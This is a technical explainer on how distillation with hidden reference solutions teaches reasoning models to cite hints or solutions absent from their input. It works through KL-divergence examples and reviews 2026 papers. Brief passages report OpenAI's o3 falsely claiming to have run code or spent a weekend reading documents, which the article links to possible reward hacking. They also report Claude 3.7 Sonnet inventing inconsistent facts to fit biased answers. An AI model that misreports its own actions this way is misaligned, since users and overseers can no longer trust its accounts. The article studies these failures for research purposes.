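# Spurious references in distilled reasoning models: how training on a teacher's reasoning teaches a model to cite material it was never given

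## How models are trained on another model's reasoning

A spurious reference is a statement in a language model's output that cites material missing from the model's input. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model working on a statistics question stopped to recheck its calculation because "the reference solution says" otherwise, although its input contained no reference solution. Models learn to make such references when developers train them on another model's reasoning.

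A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, which is often thousands of tokens long. A rollout is one complete output sampled from a model, including both the trace and the answer.

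The teacher is the model that supplies the training signal, and the student is the model that learns from it. The teacher is usually larger, but it can also be the same model as the student, given a different input. Hidden material is anything in the teacher's input during training that the student won't have when it is later used, such as a reference solution, the answer alone, a hint, or a source document. Papers call this privileged information.

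### Fine-tuning on finished traces

The simplest method trains the student to reproduce reasoning traces written by the teacher. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the standard recipe in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. Developers sample traces from a model, use a correctness filter to keep only those that reach the correct final answer, and train the student on them. For programming tasks, the filter runs the code against tests instead of comparing answers.

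Training then goes through each surviving trace one token at a time. At each position, the student computes probabilities for the next token from the problem and the trace so far, and the update raises the probability of the token that comes next in the trace. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the update is strongest for tokens the student was least likely to write itself. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a token makes sense given the student's input, so the student is trained to reproduce an odd phrase in a correct trace just as it is trained to reproduce the algebra around it.

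The recipe produces little training data from hard problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the math problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, with 32 attempts at each problem and up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. The model solved fewer than half of the problems even once. The unsolved problems would add nothing to a filtered training set, though the student presumably has the most to learn from them.

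Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had met the same problem with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, and overcame it with a step they called rationalization. For each question the model had answered wrongly, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. The prompt included a worked example to show the format, with a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, five options with "grocery cart" marked as correct, and a short justification ending with that answer. If the model's new reasoning reached the right answer, they removed the hint from the question and added the result to the training set, so that the model trained on the text "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

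That edit introduces hidden material into fine-tuning. The model that wrote the reasoning had the answer, but the student's copy of the question doesn't include it, and nothing in the training pair records this difference.

Rationalization helped in Zelikman and colleagues' experiments, but unevenly. It raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On the grade-school math set GSM8K, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%, which they did not consider substantial, but rationalization had supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training problems there. Later pipelines kept this step. An answer-blind trace is one that a model writes from the problem alone, while an answer-conditioned trace is written from a prompt that also contains the correct answer and a request to reach it. Lee and colleagues found that answer-conditioned traces make much worse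 training data for Qwen3-8B than answer-blind ones, even though every answer-conditioned trace passes the filter.

### On-policy distillation

Fine-tuning has another weakness, which has no connection to hidden material. The student practises on text the teacher wrote, and in use it must continue text of its own, mistakes included. Thinking Machines compare this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom pass through the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation swaps the jobs, so that the student writes and the teacher grades. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) set out the scheme for language models, and by 2026 there was enough work on it for Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, to map a whole field. One round goes like this:

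1. The student receives a problem and writes a rollout.
2. The teacher receives the same problem followed by the student's rollout, and processes all of it in a single pass. At every position it returns its own probabilities for the next token. It writes nothing.
3. The training program measures the gap between the two models' probabilities at each position.
4. An update to the student's weights narrows the gap. The teacher's weights stay as they are.

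The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each token, take the ratio of the probability under one model to the probability under the other, and take the logarithm of that ratio. Then average over all tokens, weighting each by its probability under the first model. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as they come apart. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the tokens v:

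KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

Suppose a student model is finding the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. It has correctly worked out that f′(x) = 6x + 2 and has written "f′(2) = 6(2)". Only two tokens can follow: "+", which leads to the correct answer of 14, or "=", which leads to 12 by omitting the 2. The student gives each token a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives "+" 0.9 and "=" 0.1. With natural logarithms, KL(teacher ‖ student) is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. If an update moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence drops to 0.037.

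The result depends on the order of the two models. With the student first, the same starting numbers give 0.511. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the self-distillation literature, write that the forward KL, with the teacher first, pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might plausibly write, while the reverse KL pushes it to settle on one of the teacher's options. According to *A Brief Overview* (2026), the reverse KL does this by penalizing any probability the student assigns to tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

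Comparing full vocabularies at every position takes a lot of memory, so most implementations score only the token the student wrote, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports. In the example, the student's penalty is log(0.5/0.1) = 1.609 for writing "=" and log(0.5/0.9) = −0.588 for writing "+". The student writes each half the time, so its average penalty is 0.511, which is again the reverse KL. Scoring only the written token is noisier than comparing full vocabularies, but gives the same result on average.

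The teacher grades each token by how probable it is given the preceding text, not by whether it is true. Thinking Machines show this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a 4-billion-parameter student treated as plain arithmetic. The much larger teacher penalized the tokens that started the student's reasoning in the wrong direction, but not the wrong final answer, because the preceding text had made that answer entirely predictable.

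On-policy distillation takes little compute and is widely used. Thinking Machines cite the Qwen team's figures for AIME 2024, a math competition, in which the method reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it to combine twelve specialist models into one, and cites consolidation recipes from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi.

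In all of this, the teacher and student work from the same input. Yang and colleagues treat this as the essential property of plain on-policy distillation, where any advantage the teacher has comes from greater ability, which the student can at least try to acquire. This applies even when the two models are the same size. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reports an experiment in which the teacher and student had identical architectures and the teacher's advantage came from prior training on GSM8K, and the student ended up outperforming the teacher.

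### Why developers add hidden material

The shortage of correct rollouts is also a problem in reinforcement learning. In the common version, a checker marks each rollout right or wrong, and the update depends on how each mark compares with the average for its group. If every rollout fails, every mark equals the average and the weights do not change, however long training runs. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) call this the learning cliff in *Off-Context GRPO*. Hidden material helps the model produce correct rollouts to learn from. When they put the opening of a correct solution into the prompt, the average reward on hard problems from the MATH benchmark rose with the length of the opening, from 0.091 with no help to 0.790 with the longest opening.

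Another motive is to save compute. A large teacher has to run alongside the student throughout training, and Yang and colleagues point out that it must also share the student's vocabulary. Using a reference solution takes almost no extra compute if the dataset already has one. A further motive is that the makers of frontier models typically show what the model did but conceal how it reasoned. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) wanted to learn from these models, so they gave their teacher a record of a stronger model's actions as hidden material. The record contained full tool calls with arguments in one variant and only the tool names in another. In a third, the model being trained first summarized the record as a hint.

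The idea is much older than language models. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) proposed that a machine could learn better if a teacher supplied explanations, comments and comparisons along with the training examples. Vapnik had earlier called this "learning using hidden information". The extra information is "privileged" because it is available only during training. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on the 2009 paper, lists some of its examples. One is predicting a patient's outcome after a year, where the privileged information is how symptoms developed at three, six and nine months. Another is classifying a biopsy image as cancerous or healthy, where the privileged information is a pathologist's written report on the image.

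Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, combined this approach with distillation. They trained a teacher on the reports, used it to produce a probability of cancer for each case, and then trained a student, which got only the images, to match both those probabilities and the true labels. They argued against having the student first reconstruct the report from the image, because predicting a report is probably harder than spotting the cancer. A student that outputs text could learn to mention a report it was never given, but theirs could output only a label.

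### Solution-seeing self-distillation

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas for reasoning models. Its procedure follows the four steps of on-policy distillation with two changes: the teacher is a copy of the student frozen before training began, and the teacher's input contains a reference solution. The teacher's prompt includes an instruction to study the solution and then solve the problem afresh, but the teacher still writes nothing. The instruction only provides context for scoring the student's rollout.

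Zhao and colleagues capped rollouts at 1,024 tokens and compared the teacher's and student's probabilities across the full vocabulary at each position. Robert and Qader note that, with Qwen3's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, this requires two tables of about 1,024 by 150,000 probabilities for every rollout. Zhao and colleagues used the forward KL for the comparison because it had done best in a trial on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, where it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% in 50 steps, against 37.5% with the reverse KL. They also had to cap how much any single vocabulary entry could contribute at each position. Without the cap, stylistic tokens, such as the connectives used in reasoning, had the largest gaps between teacher and student and outweighed the mathematical ones.

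Averaged over three math competitions, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.1% to 43.4% at its best checkpoints, and Qwen3-8B improved from 61.8% to 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for reinforcement learning. Robert and Qader observe that AIME has only thirty questions, so one answer moves the score by more than three points, and that picking the best checkpoint inflates the result. Still, the approach needs no larger model and provides a training signal on every token, even when the student gets the problem wrong. These advantages may explain why more than two hundred works have followed.

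Papers call the method on-policy self-distillation, or OPSD, but the name's meaning varies. Penaloza and colleagues use it for an objective that adds a reward for completing the task and uses the reverse KL. Robert and Qader describe a similar method, SDPO, which gives the teacher feedback, such as a program's error messages, instead of a solution, and lets the teacher change during training.

### One problem through all three methods

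Zhao and colleagues use the derivative problem above as an illustration. The table shows what each model has in its context when each method is applied to that problem.

| Method | Who writes the text, and from what input | What judges the text, and from what input |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, answer-blind trace | Teacher: the problem | Correctness filter: is the final answer 14? |
| Fine-tuning, answer-conditioned trace | Teacher: the problem, the answer 14, a request to reach it | Correctness filter: is the final answer 14? |
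| On-policy distillation | Student: the problem | Larger teacher: the problem and the rollout so far |
| Solution-seeing self-distillation | Student: the problem | Same model, frozen: the problem, the reference solution and the rollout so far |

In both kinds of fine-tuning, the student trains on the problem followed by the finished trace. If the trace is answer-conditioned, the student's prompt no longer includes the line giving 14 as the answer, but any use the writer made of that line remains in the trace.

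In on-policy distillation, the student might write "f′(2) = 6(2)" and then "=". Given the same problem and the same half-finished line, the larger teacher assigns a higher probability to "+" than to "=" because it is better at calculus. Training then raises the student's probability of writing "+".

Self-distillation can produce the same correction for a different reason. The student's prompt consists of the word "Problem", the question, and the word "Answer". The teacher's prompt also includes the question, followed by "Here is a reference solution", the working, which ends f′(2) = 6(2) + 2 = 14, and a request to solve the problem in its own way. After "6(2)", the teacher can favor "+" simply because the same line is already in its prompt. The phrase "reference solution" also appears twice in the teacher's prompt but nowhere in the student's.

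## What a spurious reference is and what it is not

In the statistics example from Yang and colleagues, the model relied on the missing solution before it rechecked its calculation. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct after solution-seeing self-distillation, with a teacher whose input included correct reasoning traces from a much larger model. It was asked whether a sample mean lay within $1 of the population mean. It set out to calculate both means and wrote "Given that the reference solution uses 9 values", so it assumed the sample had nine prices. It rechecked the calculation later, after writing that the reference solution gave the answer "No".

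Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reported a milder version. Their teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student whose prompt also includes an expert's response or a passage of text. A teacher given a passage may well begin, accurately, with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...". The students received only the question, yet they sometimes began the same way. The paper does not report how often this happened, and its fix is to not train on the first few tokens. Such an opening probably does little damage, whereas in the statistics trace the imaginary solution changed what the model did next.

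### A definition

A statement in a model's output is a spurious reference if it meets three conditions:

1. The statement cites or presupposes an item supplied to the model, such as a solution, a hint, an example or a passage.
2. The model's input contains no such item.
3. During training, the teacher's input contained items of that kind.

"Presupposes" covers a remark like "this doesn't match the expected answer, so I'll try again", which names no document but makes sense only if there is one. The input is everything that reaches the model from outside, including instructions, earlier messages, files and tool results. The model's own trace does not count as input, even though the software feeds it back in at every token. The third condition requires only items of the same kind because the student is usually working on a new problem, for which no teacher saw a solution.

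A reference can be spurious even when the fact attached to it is correct. In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. The teacher had text from Wikipedia articles in its prompt, while the student had only questions. The student could answer none of the questions before this training, and afterwards it got every detail right on 89% of them. If that student writes "Based on the text" and then gives a correct fact about an earthquake, the reference is still spurious because the student was given no text.

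Papers usually call the phenomenon leakage, or privileged information leakage, but they also use the word for other things. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, measures leakage as the fraction of outputs that refer to the hidden material, which is close to the definition above. In *DemoPSD* (2026), leakage means that the student's weights come to encode correlations between problems and their reference answers. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) mean a loss of privacy, in which an outsider can work out which records the developers trained on. Readers should check what each paper counted before comparing leakage figures.

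### Three grades of dependence

Hidden material can also affect a student that never cites it. Citing the material openly is different from reasoning as if the answer were known, and both are different from having memorized reference content in the weights.

Open citation is the easiest form to count. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe students "learning to hallucinate a non-existent hint". They search each trace for twelve phrases, including "the hint says", "reference solution" and "are given the answer", and report the average number of matches per trace. A low count is weaker evidence than a high one because the phrase list can miss citations. For one set of 588 traces, they also had GPT-5.6 Sol check every occurrence of "hint" and "reference", and it found nine citations that the list had missed. Those nine account for the entire figure they report for that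 set, 0.015 per trace.

A trace can also read as if its writer knew the answer, without saying so. On the derivative problem, a trace might begin "this should come to 14, so let's confirm it", which presupposes a supplied answer and so meets the first condition. On a harder problem, a trace might instead choose the one obscure substitution that works, with no false starts and no reason given for the choice. Wu and colleagues call this implicit post hoc rationalization and note that each step may look plausible to the student. No single sentence in such a trace is a spurious reference, but the trace is anchored, meaning that it depends measurably on an answer its writer could see.

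To measure anchoring they use two scores devised by Guangyue Peng and colleagues. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's wording, leaving out whatever the question already contains, that turns up in the trace, with rare words counting for more. Probabilistic anchoring asks how much easier the trace makes it for a model to recite the reference solution. Let Q be the question, R the trace and A the reference solution, and let ℓ be the average base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token of A. Then:

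anchoring = ( ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q) ) / ( −ℓ(A | Q) )

The software limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the average is −0.50 given the question alone and −0.45 once the trace is added, the score is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. A score of 100% would mean the trace made the reference solution certain.

Neither score proves dependence by itself, because an honest correct trace also contains the answer and much of the same mathematics. The scores are more useful for comparing traces that all solve the same problem. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B prepare hints from the reference solutions to 197 hard problems, then continue its own failed attempts with the hint in the prompt. They instructed it not to discuss the hint, but when it wrote freely, its traces still averaged 25.44 phrase matches. The average fell to 0.02 when the software blocked every token that the model gave a probability of 2% or less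 without the hint.

Anchoring fell much less. On the 60 problems solved in both conditions, probabilistic anchoring fell from 8.41% to 5.58%, and lexical anchoring barely changed, from 85.04% to 84.47%. So traces can lose nearly all their citations and keep most of their measured dependence. It is hard to say how much of the remaining dependence is real, because the natural comparison is with answer-blind solutions to the same problems, and the model had found none in 64 attempts at each.

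Memorized reference content is the least visible grade. Yang and colleagues argue that when the teacher can see the solution and the student cannot, the student can keep approaching the teacher only by storing associations between problems and their solutions in its weights. Lu and colleagues looked for traces of training records in students by trying to tell which pairs of problems and reference answers the students had trained on. They measure success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5.

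The obvious test is whether the student assigns the reference answer an unusually high probability. This test scored 0.516 on a Qwen3-1.7B student trained on mathematics, barely better than guessing. Lu and colleagues then sampled eight fresh traces per record from the student, with the reference answer in its prompt. They compared each token's probability with the highest probability given to it by any of eight other models trained without the record. This method averaged 0.875 across fifteen students. In the mathematics experiment, only about 7% of tokens stood out above all eight models, which helps explain why averages over whole traces had missed the effect.

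This shows that training records affect the student, but it's weaker evidence that the reference answers do. The student had practised on the problems, which alone might explain the effect. Shenfeld and colleagues' disaster questions are better evidence that content can pass from the teacher's prompt into the student's weights, since the student knew none of the facts beforehand. Memorized content becomes a spurious reference only when the model attributes it to something it was supposedly given.

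### Failures that look similar

A spurious reference is a false claim about the model's input, so anyone who has the prompt can check it. An ordinary factual hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as an invented release date for a film, and checking it takes outside knowledge. The two often occur together, because a model that has just written "the reference solution says" has no solution to copy from and will usually invent its contents.

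Unfaithful reasoning is nearly the reverse of a spurious reference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the process that actually produced the answer. Many earlier experiments planted a bias or a hint in the prompt to see whether the model would follow it without mentioning it. A spurious reference instead cites a hint that isn't in the prompt.

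Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They gave each model 7,400 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked a reversed pair of questions about the release dates of two films, it answered yes in 48 of 50 attempts and gave different dates for the same film to make the answers fit. Between about 3% and 20% of pairs were unfaithful, depending on the model. This resembles an anchored trace, since in both the conclusion seems to come before the argument. But the conclusion in these experiments came from the model's own bias, while the writer of an answer-conditioned trace had the answer in its prompt.

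A spurious reference can even be faithful. If the student in the statistics example really did recheck its work because it had just written that the solution's answer was "No", then the trace gives the true reason for the recheck, even though the student was never given a solution.

Reinforcement learning can also leave useless text in reasoning traces. Rewarding a correct answer makes the whole rollout more likely, including any sentences that contributed nothing to the answer. Some researchers call these leftovers vestigial reasoning. In one test, a model had learned to approve or refuse loan applications according to a hidden rule about the applicant's nationality, and it gave much the same answers when it was prevented from writing any reasoning. Vestigial text comes from the model's own training rollouts, where it had the same kind of input as it has in use. A spurious reference such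 as "Based on the text..." may be just as useless, but the student learned it from a teacher that had been given a text.

Models can also memorize test answers. Robert and Qader note that pretraining data contains part of the AIME 2024 competition, and that some models can complete half of its problem statements from memory yet fail on benchmarks released after their training data ended. The source there is the test itself, which found its way into the training text, and the benefit disappears on new problems. The habit of citing a reference solution can show up on problems nobody had written when training took place. (The distinction blurs if a training problem later reappears in a test, since a student that had memorized its reference solution would get the same unearned credit.)

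Some developers want a model to absorb its prompt. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes this technique, context distillation, as moving behavior that a prompt induces into the model's parameters. For example, a teacher with a page of guidelines in its prompt might train a student to follow them without the page. Shenfeld and colleagues present their own method as a relative of context distillation that uses a separate demonstration for every question, whereas earlier work mostly used one fixed text. Context distillation works in largely the same way as solution-seeing self-distillation, but its guidelines apply to every question, so the student can learn to follow them unseen. A reference solution applies to only one problem, so all the student can carry over to the next is the habit of mentioning one.

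OpenAI's o3 produced a similar symptom whose cause remains in dispute. In 2025 the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of the model claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In another exchange, o3 claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. One explanation is that the model was imitating a human professional, who could plausibly make such claims, and inventing details as it went. Another is that reinforcement learning had rewarded it for exploiting flaws in its training tasks, and this led to a general habit of presenting plausible claims as fact. Neither explanation requires a teacher with hidden material, but OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training to rule out such a teacher.

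### Six hard cases

The table applies the definition to six borderline outputs. In all but the last row, the teacher's input during training is known to have contained items of the relevant kind.

| Output | Cites or presupposes a supplied item? | Is the item missing from the input? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem includes a hint, and the student writes "using the hint" | Yes | No | Not spurious |
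| The student refers to a result it derived earlier as "the given answer" | No, it means its own result | Not applicable | Not spurious, only badly worded |
| The teacher cites the reference solution in its own prompt | Yes | No | Not spurious |
| A student trained to absorb guidelines writes "my guidelines require this", and its prompt has none | Yes | Yes | Spurious, even if the guidelines did require it |
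| The student states the correct answer in its first line and cites nothing | No | Yes | Not spurious, possibly anchored |
| A model with an unknown training history writes "as the passage states", and there is no passage | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

Whether "given answer" is a spurious reference depends on what the phrase refers to. If the student worked out 12 earlier in the trace and now calls it the given answer, it has mislabeled its own work. If 12 appears nowhere earlier in the trace or in the problem, the phrase is a spurious reference. Wu and colleagues include "given answer" in their phrase list, so their software would count both cases. *IdeaAnchor* had the same problem with phrases such as "according to the criteria". Once the training data had some protection against leakage, most of the remaining matches were false alarms.

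Teacher models often cite their own prompts. In *VISTA* (2026), a Qwen3-8B teacher explicitly referred to the reference solution in 63% of its responses at the start of training, and in 48% after 75 steps of training meant to bring it closer to the student. These citations are all accurate because the teacher's prompt contains the solution. They would become spurious if a developer removed the solution from the prompt and trained a student to reproduce the responses.

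The last row is undecided because nobody can check the third condition from the output. The output shows whether a statement cites material as if it had been supplied, and the prompt shows whether it was, but only the training setup records what the teacher saw. Even a developer with full records knows only that the teacher had such items, and the model could have picked up phrases like "as the passage states" from ordinary text, where they are common. Following the habit through training gives better evidence, as Yang and colleagues did when they found citations increasing over 100 steps. So does training a second copy of the model with the hidden material removed from the teacher's prompt.

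## Why a student copies the mention and invents the content

Suppose a training problem asks a yes-or-no question. The answer in the teacher's reference solution is Yes half the time and No half the time, and nothing in the problem lets the student tell which. Either way, the teacher has a 40% probability of writing "the reference solution says" at a certain point, after which it always reports the answer correctly, and a 60% probability of continuing with ordinary working. A student that learns to match this teacher as closely as it can will write the phrase 40% of the time and then pick Yes or No at even odds.

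### The best imitation without the reference

To see why, treat the phrase as a single token and measure the gap with the forward KL divergence. Let s be the student's probability of writing the phrase. The teacher's probability is 0.4 with either reference, so the loss at this position is:

0.4 · log(0.4/s) + 0.6 · log(0.6/(1 − s))

Logarithms in this section are base 2, so the loss is in bits. If s is 0.001 before training, the loss is 3.02 bits. Training raises s, and the loss reaches zero at s = 0.4.

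At the next token the reference matters. If it says Yes, the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 1, and if it says No, a probability of 0. The student has to choose one probability, q, for both cases. Its average loss is:

½ · log(1/q) + ½ · log(1/(1 − q))

A student that leans heavily toward Yes, with q = 0.9, has an average loss of 1.74 bits. The loss is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is exactly 1 bit.

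The student minimizes the forward KL by giving each token the teacher's probability averaged over the references the student can't tell apart. This average is ½ · 0.4 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.4 for the phrase and ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 for "Yes".

The 40% figure depends on scoring each position separately. Once the student writes the phrase, it has to guess, and the loss at the phrase doesn't include the later loss from that guess. Suppose the teacher reports the reference correctly 99% of the time and training minimizes the reverse KL over the whole rollout, so that the later loss counts too. A guess then adds 2.33 bits on average, and the best rate for the phrase falls from 40% to about 12%. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines its objective over whole rollouts but follows the common practice of computing each token's update from the gap at that token alone. Such an update doesn't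 discourage the student from writing a phrase that leads to a guess.

What training scores also affects how fast the phrase spreads. A full-vocabulary comparison raises the phrase's probability wherever the teacher favors it, even if the student never writes it. When training scores only the tokens the student wrote, it can reward the phrase only after the student happens to write it. *Mismatch Matters* shows that the expected push toward a token approaches zero as the student's probability of writing it approaches zero. In the example, with s = 0.001, the push is about 0.009 bits, so a student that almost never mentions reference solutions may take a long time to start.

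### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

In April 2026 Yang and colleagues put this reasoning into a general formula. Let T(· | r) be the teacher's probabilities for the next token when its prompt contains reference r, let T̄ be the average of those probabilities over references, and let S be the student's probabilities. Then:

average of KL( T(· | r) ‖ S ) = KL( T̄ ‖ S ) + I

The left side is the self-distillation loss. The first term on the right is the loss against the averaged teacher, and I is the mutual information between the next token and the reference, given the problem and the text so far. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing helps in predicting another. Here it is the average, over references, of the divergence between the teacher with that reference and the averaged teacher:

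I = average of KL( T(· | r) ‖ T̄ )

The proof splits log(T/S) into log(T/T̄) + log(T̄/S). Averaging the first term gives I. The second term doesn't depend on the reference, so averaging it over references replaces the weight T with T̄ and leaves KL(T̄ ‖ S). Only the second term depends on the student's probabilities, so no change to the student can reduce I.

| Token | Teacher if the reference says Yes | Teacher if it says No | Averaged teacher | Mutual information at that position |
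|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the reference solution says" | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 bits |
| "Yes", right after the phrase | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |

At the phrase, both versions of the teacher equal the average, so the mutual information is zero. At the content, each version gives probability 1 to a token that has probability 0.5 under the average, so the mutual information is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. This is the same bit that remained when the student guessed at even odds.

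*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves the same split and draws two further conclusions. First, a student too small to match the averaged teacher exactly still has it as its target, but ends up further from it. Second, the gap between teacher and student before training divides into a shift the student can learn and a variation it cannot. In the example, training can close all of the 3.02-bit starting gap at the phrase, but none of the 1-bit gap at the content if the student starts there at even odds.

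Yang and colleagues use the formula to explain two observations. In their runs, the divergence between teacher and student soon stopped falling, as expected if most of the remaining divergence was mutual information. They also argue that the remaining loss keeps producing updates that push the student to memorize references, which they call the mathematical origin of leakage.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, describe the same division in words, as a capability gap that training can close and an information gap that it can't. One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the mutual-information account, at least as an explanation of falling accuracy. They gave a hint to the teacher only, to the student only, or to both. When only one model had the hint, performance improved early and declined later, while the student's outputs lost most of their variety. The decline occurred even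 when only the student had the hint, although the mutual information is zero in that case because the teacher's probabilities don't depend on the hint.

### Where the stock phrase comes from

The formula explains well why the student can't predict what the reference contains, but not why it mentions a reference at all. The mutual information at the phrase is zero, so the phrase contributes nothing to the term that Yang and colleagues blame. The student learns the phrase from the other term, the match to the averaged teacher. They call this term the ideal objective and describe its gradient as benign. But the averaged teacher in the example cites a reference solution 40% of the time. A student that matched it perfectly, without noise or memorization, would cite one just as often, on problems for which it was never given a reference.

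This argument uses only the paper's equations, and it still holds if the example is relaxed somewhat. A real teacher probably cites some references more often than others. If it wrote the phrase 30% of the time with one reference and 50% of the time with the other, the average would still be 40%, and the mutual information at the phrase would be only 0.03 bits.

Their appendix supports this reading. They note there that if the teacher favors wording such as "according to the hint", self-distillation will push the student toward the same wording even when it adds nothing to the reasoning. The student is then imitating the teacher's habits, which requires no mutual information.

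Their comparison of training variants is also consistent with imitation. Citations increased most when the training target was the teacher's single most probable token, and least when training considered only the student's most probable token. They explain this order by how many tokens carry reference-specific information into the update. By that measure, citations should have increased most in the full-vocabulary version, so they add that the teacher's top token carries the information in a more concentrated form. Imitation gives a simpler explanation. Training on only the teacher's top choice turns a phrase with 60% probability into one with 100%, while training on only the student's top choice will seldom include a phrase the student hardly ever writes. Both explanations predict this order, so the experiment doesn't show which is right.

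Averaging does predict that citations will level off once the student cites as often as the teacher. In Yang and colleagues' runs, citations were still rising after 100 steps. The student may not have reached the teacher's rate by then, or the teacher's rate may have been rising too.

### Training noise and memorized references

An update uses the reference in front of the teacher, not the average over all possible references. Yang and colleagues therefore split the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the student's weights change, into two parts:

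g(r) = g* + δ(r)

g* = −Σᵥ T̄(v) ∇log S(v)

δ(r) = −Σᵥ [ T(v | r) − T̄(v) ] ∇log S(v)

The sums run over the tokens v, and ∇log S(v) is the direction in the weights that makes token v more likely. Training moves the weights against the gradient. The term g* moves the student toward the averaged teacher, while δ is the deviation caused by this particular reference and averages to zero over references. At the phrase, the teacher gives the same probabilities with either reference, so δ is zero and the whole update comes from g*. At the content, a Yes reference raises the probability of "Yes" in proportion to 1 − q, and a No reference lowers it in proportion to q. If the student is already at even odds, g* is zero there and the whole update comes from δ.

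They infer two phases from this. Early on, g* is large and the student improves. As the student approaches the averaged teacher, g* shrinks but δ doesn't, because the size of δ depends on the mutual information. The later updates are therefore mostly noise, and they argue that this noise accumulates until the model has encoded links between problems and references.

The first half of this argument is sound, but noise alone doesn't establish the second half. If each visit to the problem brought a freshly drawn reference, a run of Yes references would raise q, which would make the next Yes push weaker and the next No push stronger. The student would hover around even odds. Yang and colleagues rightly point out that a large network is more complicated than a single probability, and that errors that average to zero need not cancel over thousands of updates. But that doesn't show that the errors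 lead toward memorized references in particular. They argue that they do because weights that encode the link between problem and reference have a lower loss, so training keeps them. This conflicts with their first result, that the mutual information is irreducible, because such weights would let the student predict the reference from the problem and so reduce the loss.

The conflict comes from what the average is taken over. Training sets normally pair each problem with one fixed reference. Yang and colleagues reply that the student can't see the reference or derive it from the problem, so the reference remains uncertain for the student. That is reasonable for a new problem, but the training loss depends only on the pairs in the dataset. If a problem always comes with a reference that says Yes, every training step on that problem pushes q in the same direction, and a student with enough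 capacity can reach zero loss by learning the answer. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the corresponding result that when the teacher's extra context is fixed, the training target is the teacher with that context. On this view, Yang and colleagues are describing ordinary memorization, as happens when a model trains too long on a small set of questions and answers.

The objection seems right to me as far as the training set goes, but it leaves the Yes/No example useful.

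A student first learns patterns that hold across many problems. The phrase that mentions a reference is the same on every problem, so the student learns it early. The content of each reference helps with only one problem and has to be memorized separately. Until the student has memorized a particular reference, it does best by treating similar problems alike, which amounts to averaging over their references. It has no memorized reference for a new problem, so only the phrase carries over.

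Yang and colleagues' training setup is also evidence against memorization as the source of the citations. They trained on about 123,000 problems in batches of 256. If the run in which they counted citations used the same settings, 100 steps covered at most 25,600 problems, and an ordinary pass through the data would not have repeated any of them. Memorizing a reference can't lower the loss on a problem the model doesn't see again, whereas a habit of citing references lowers the loss on the next batch.

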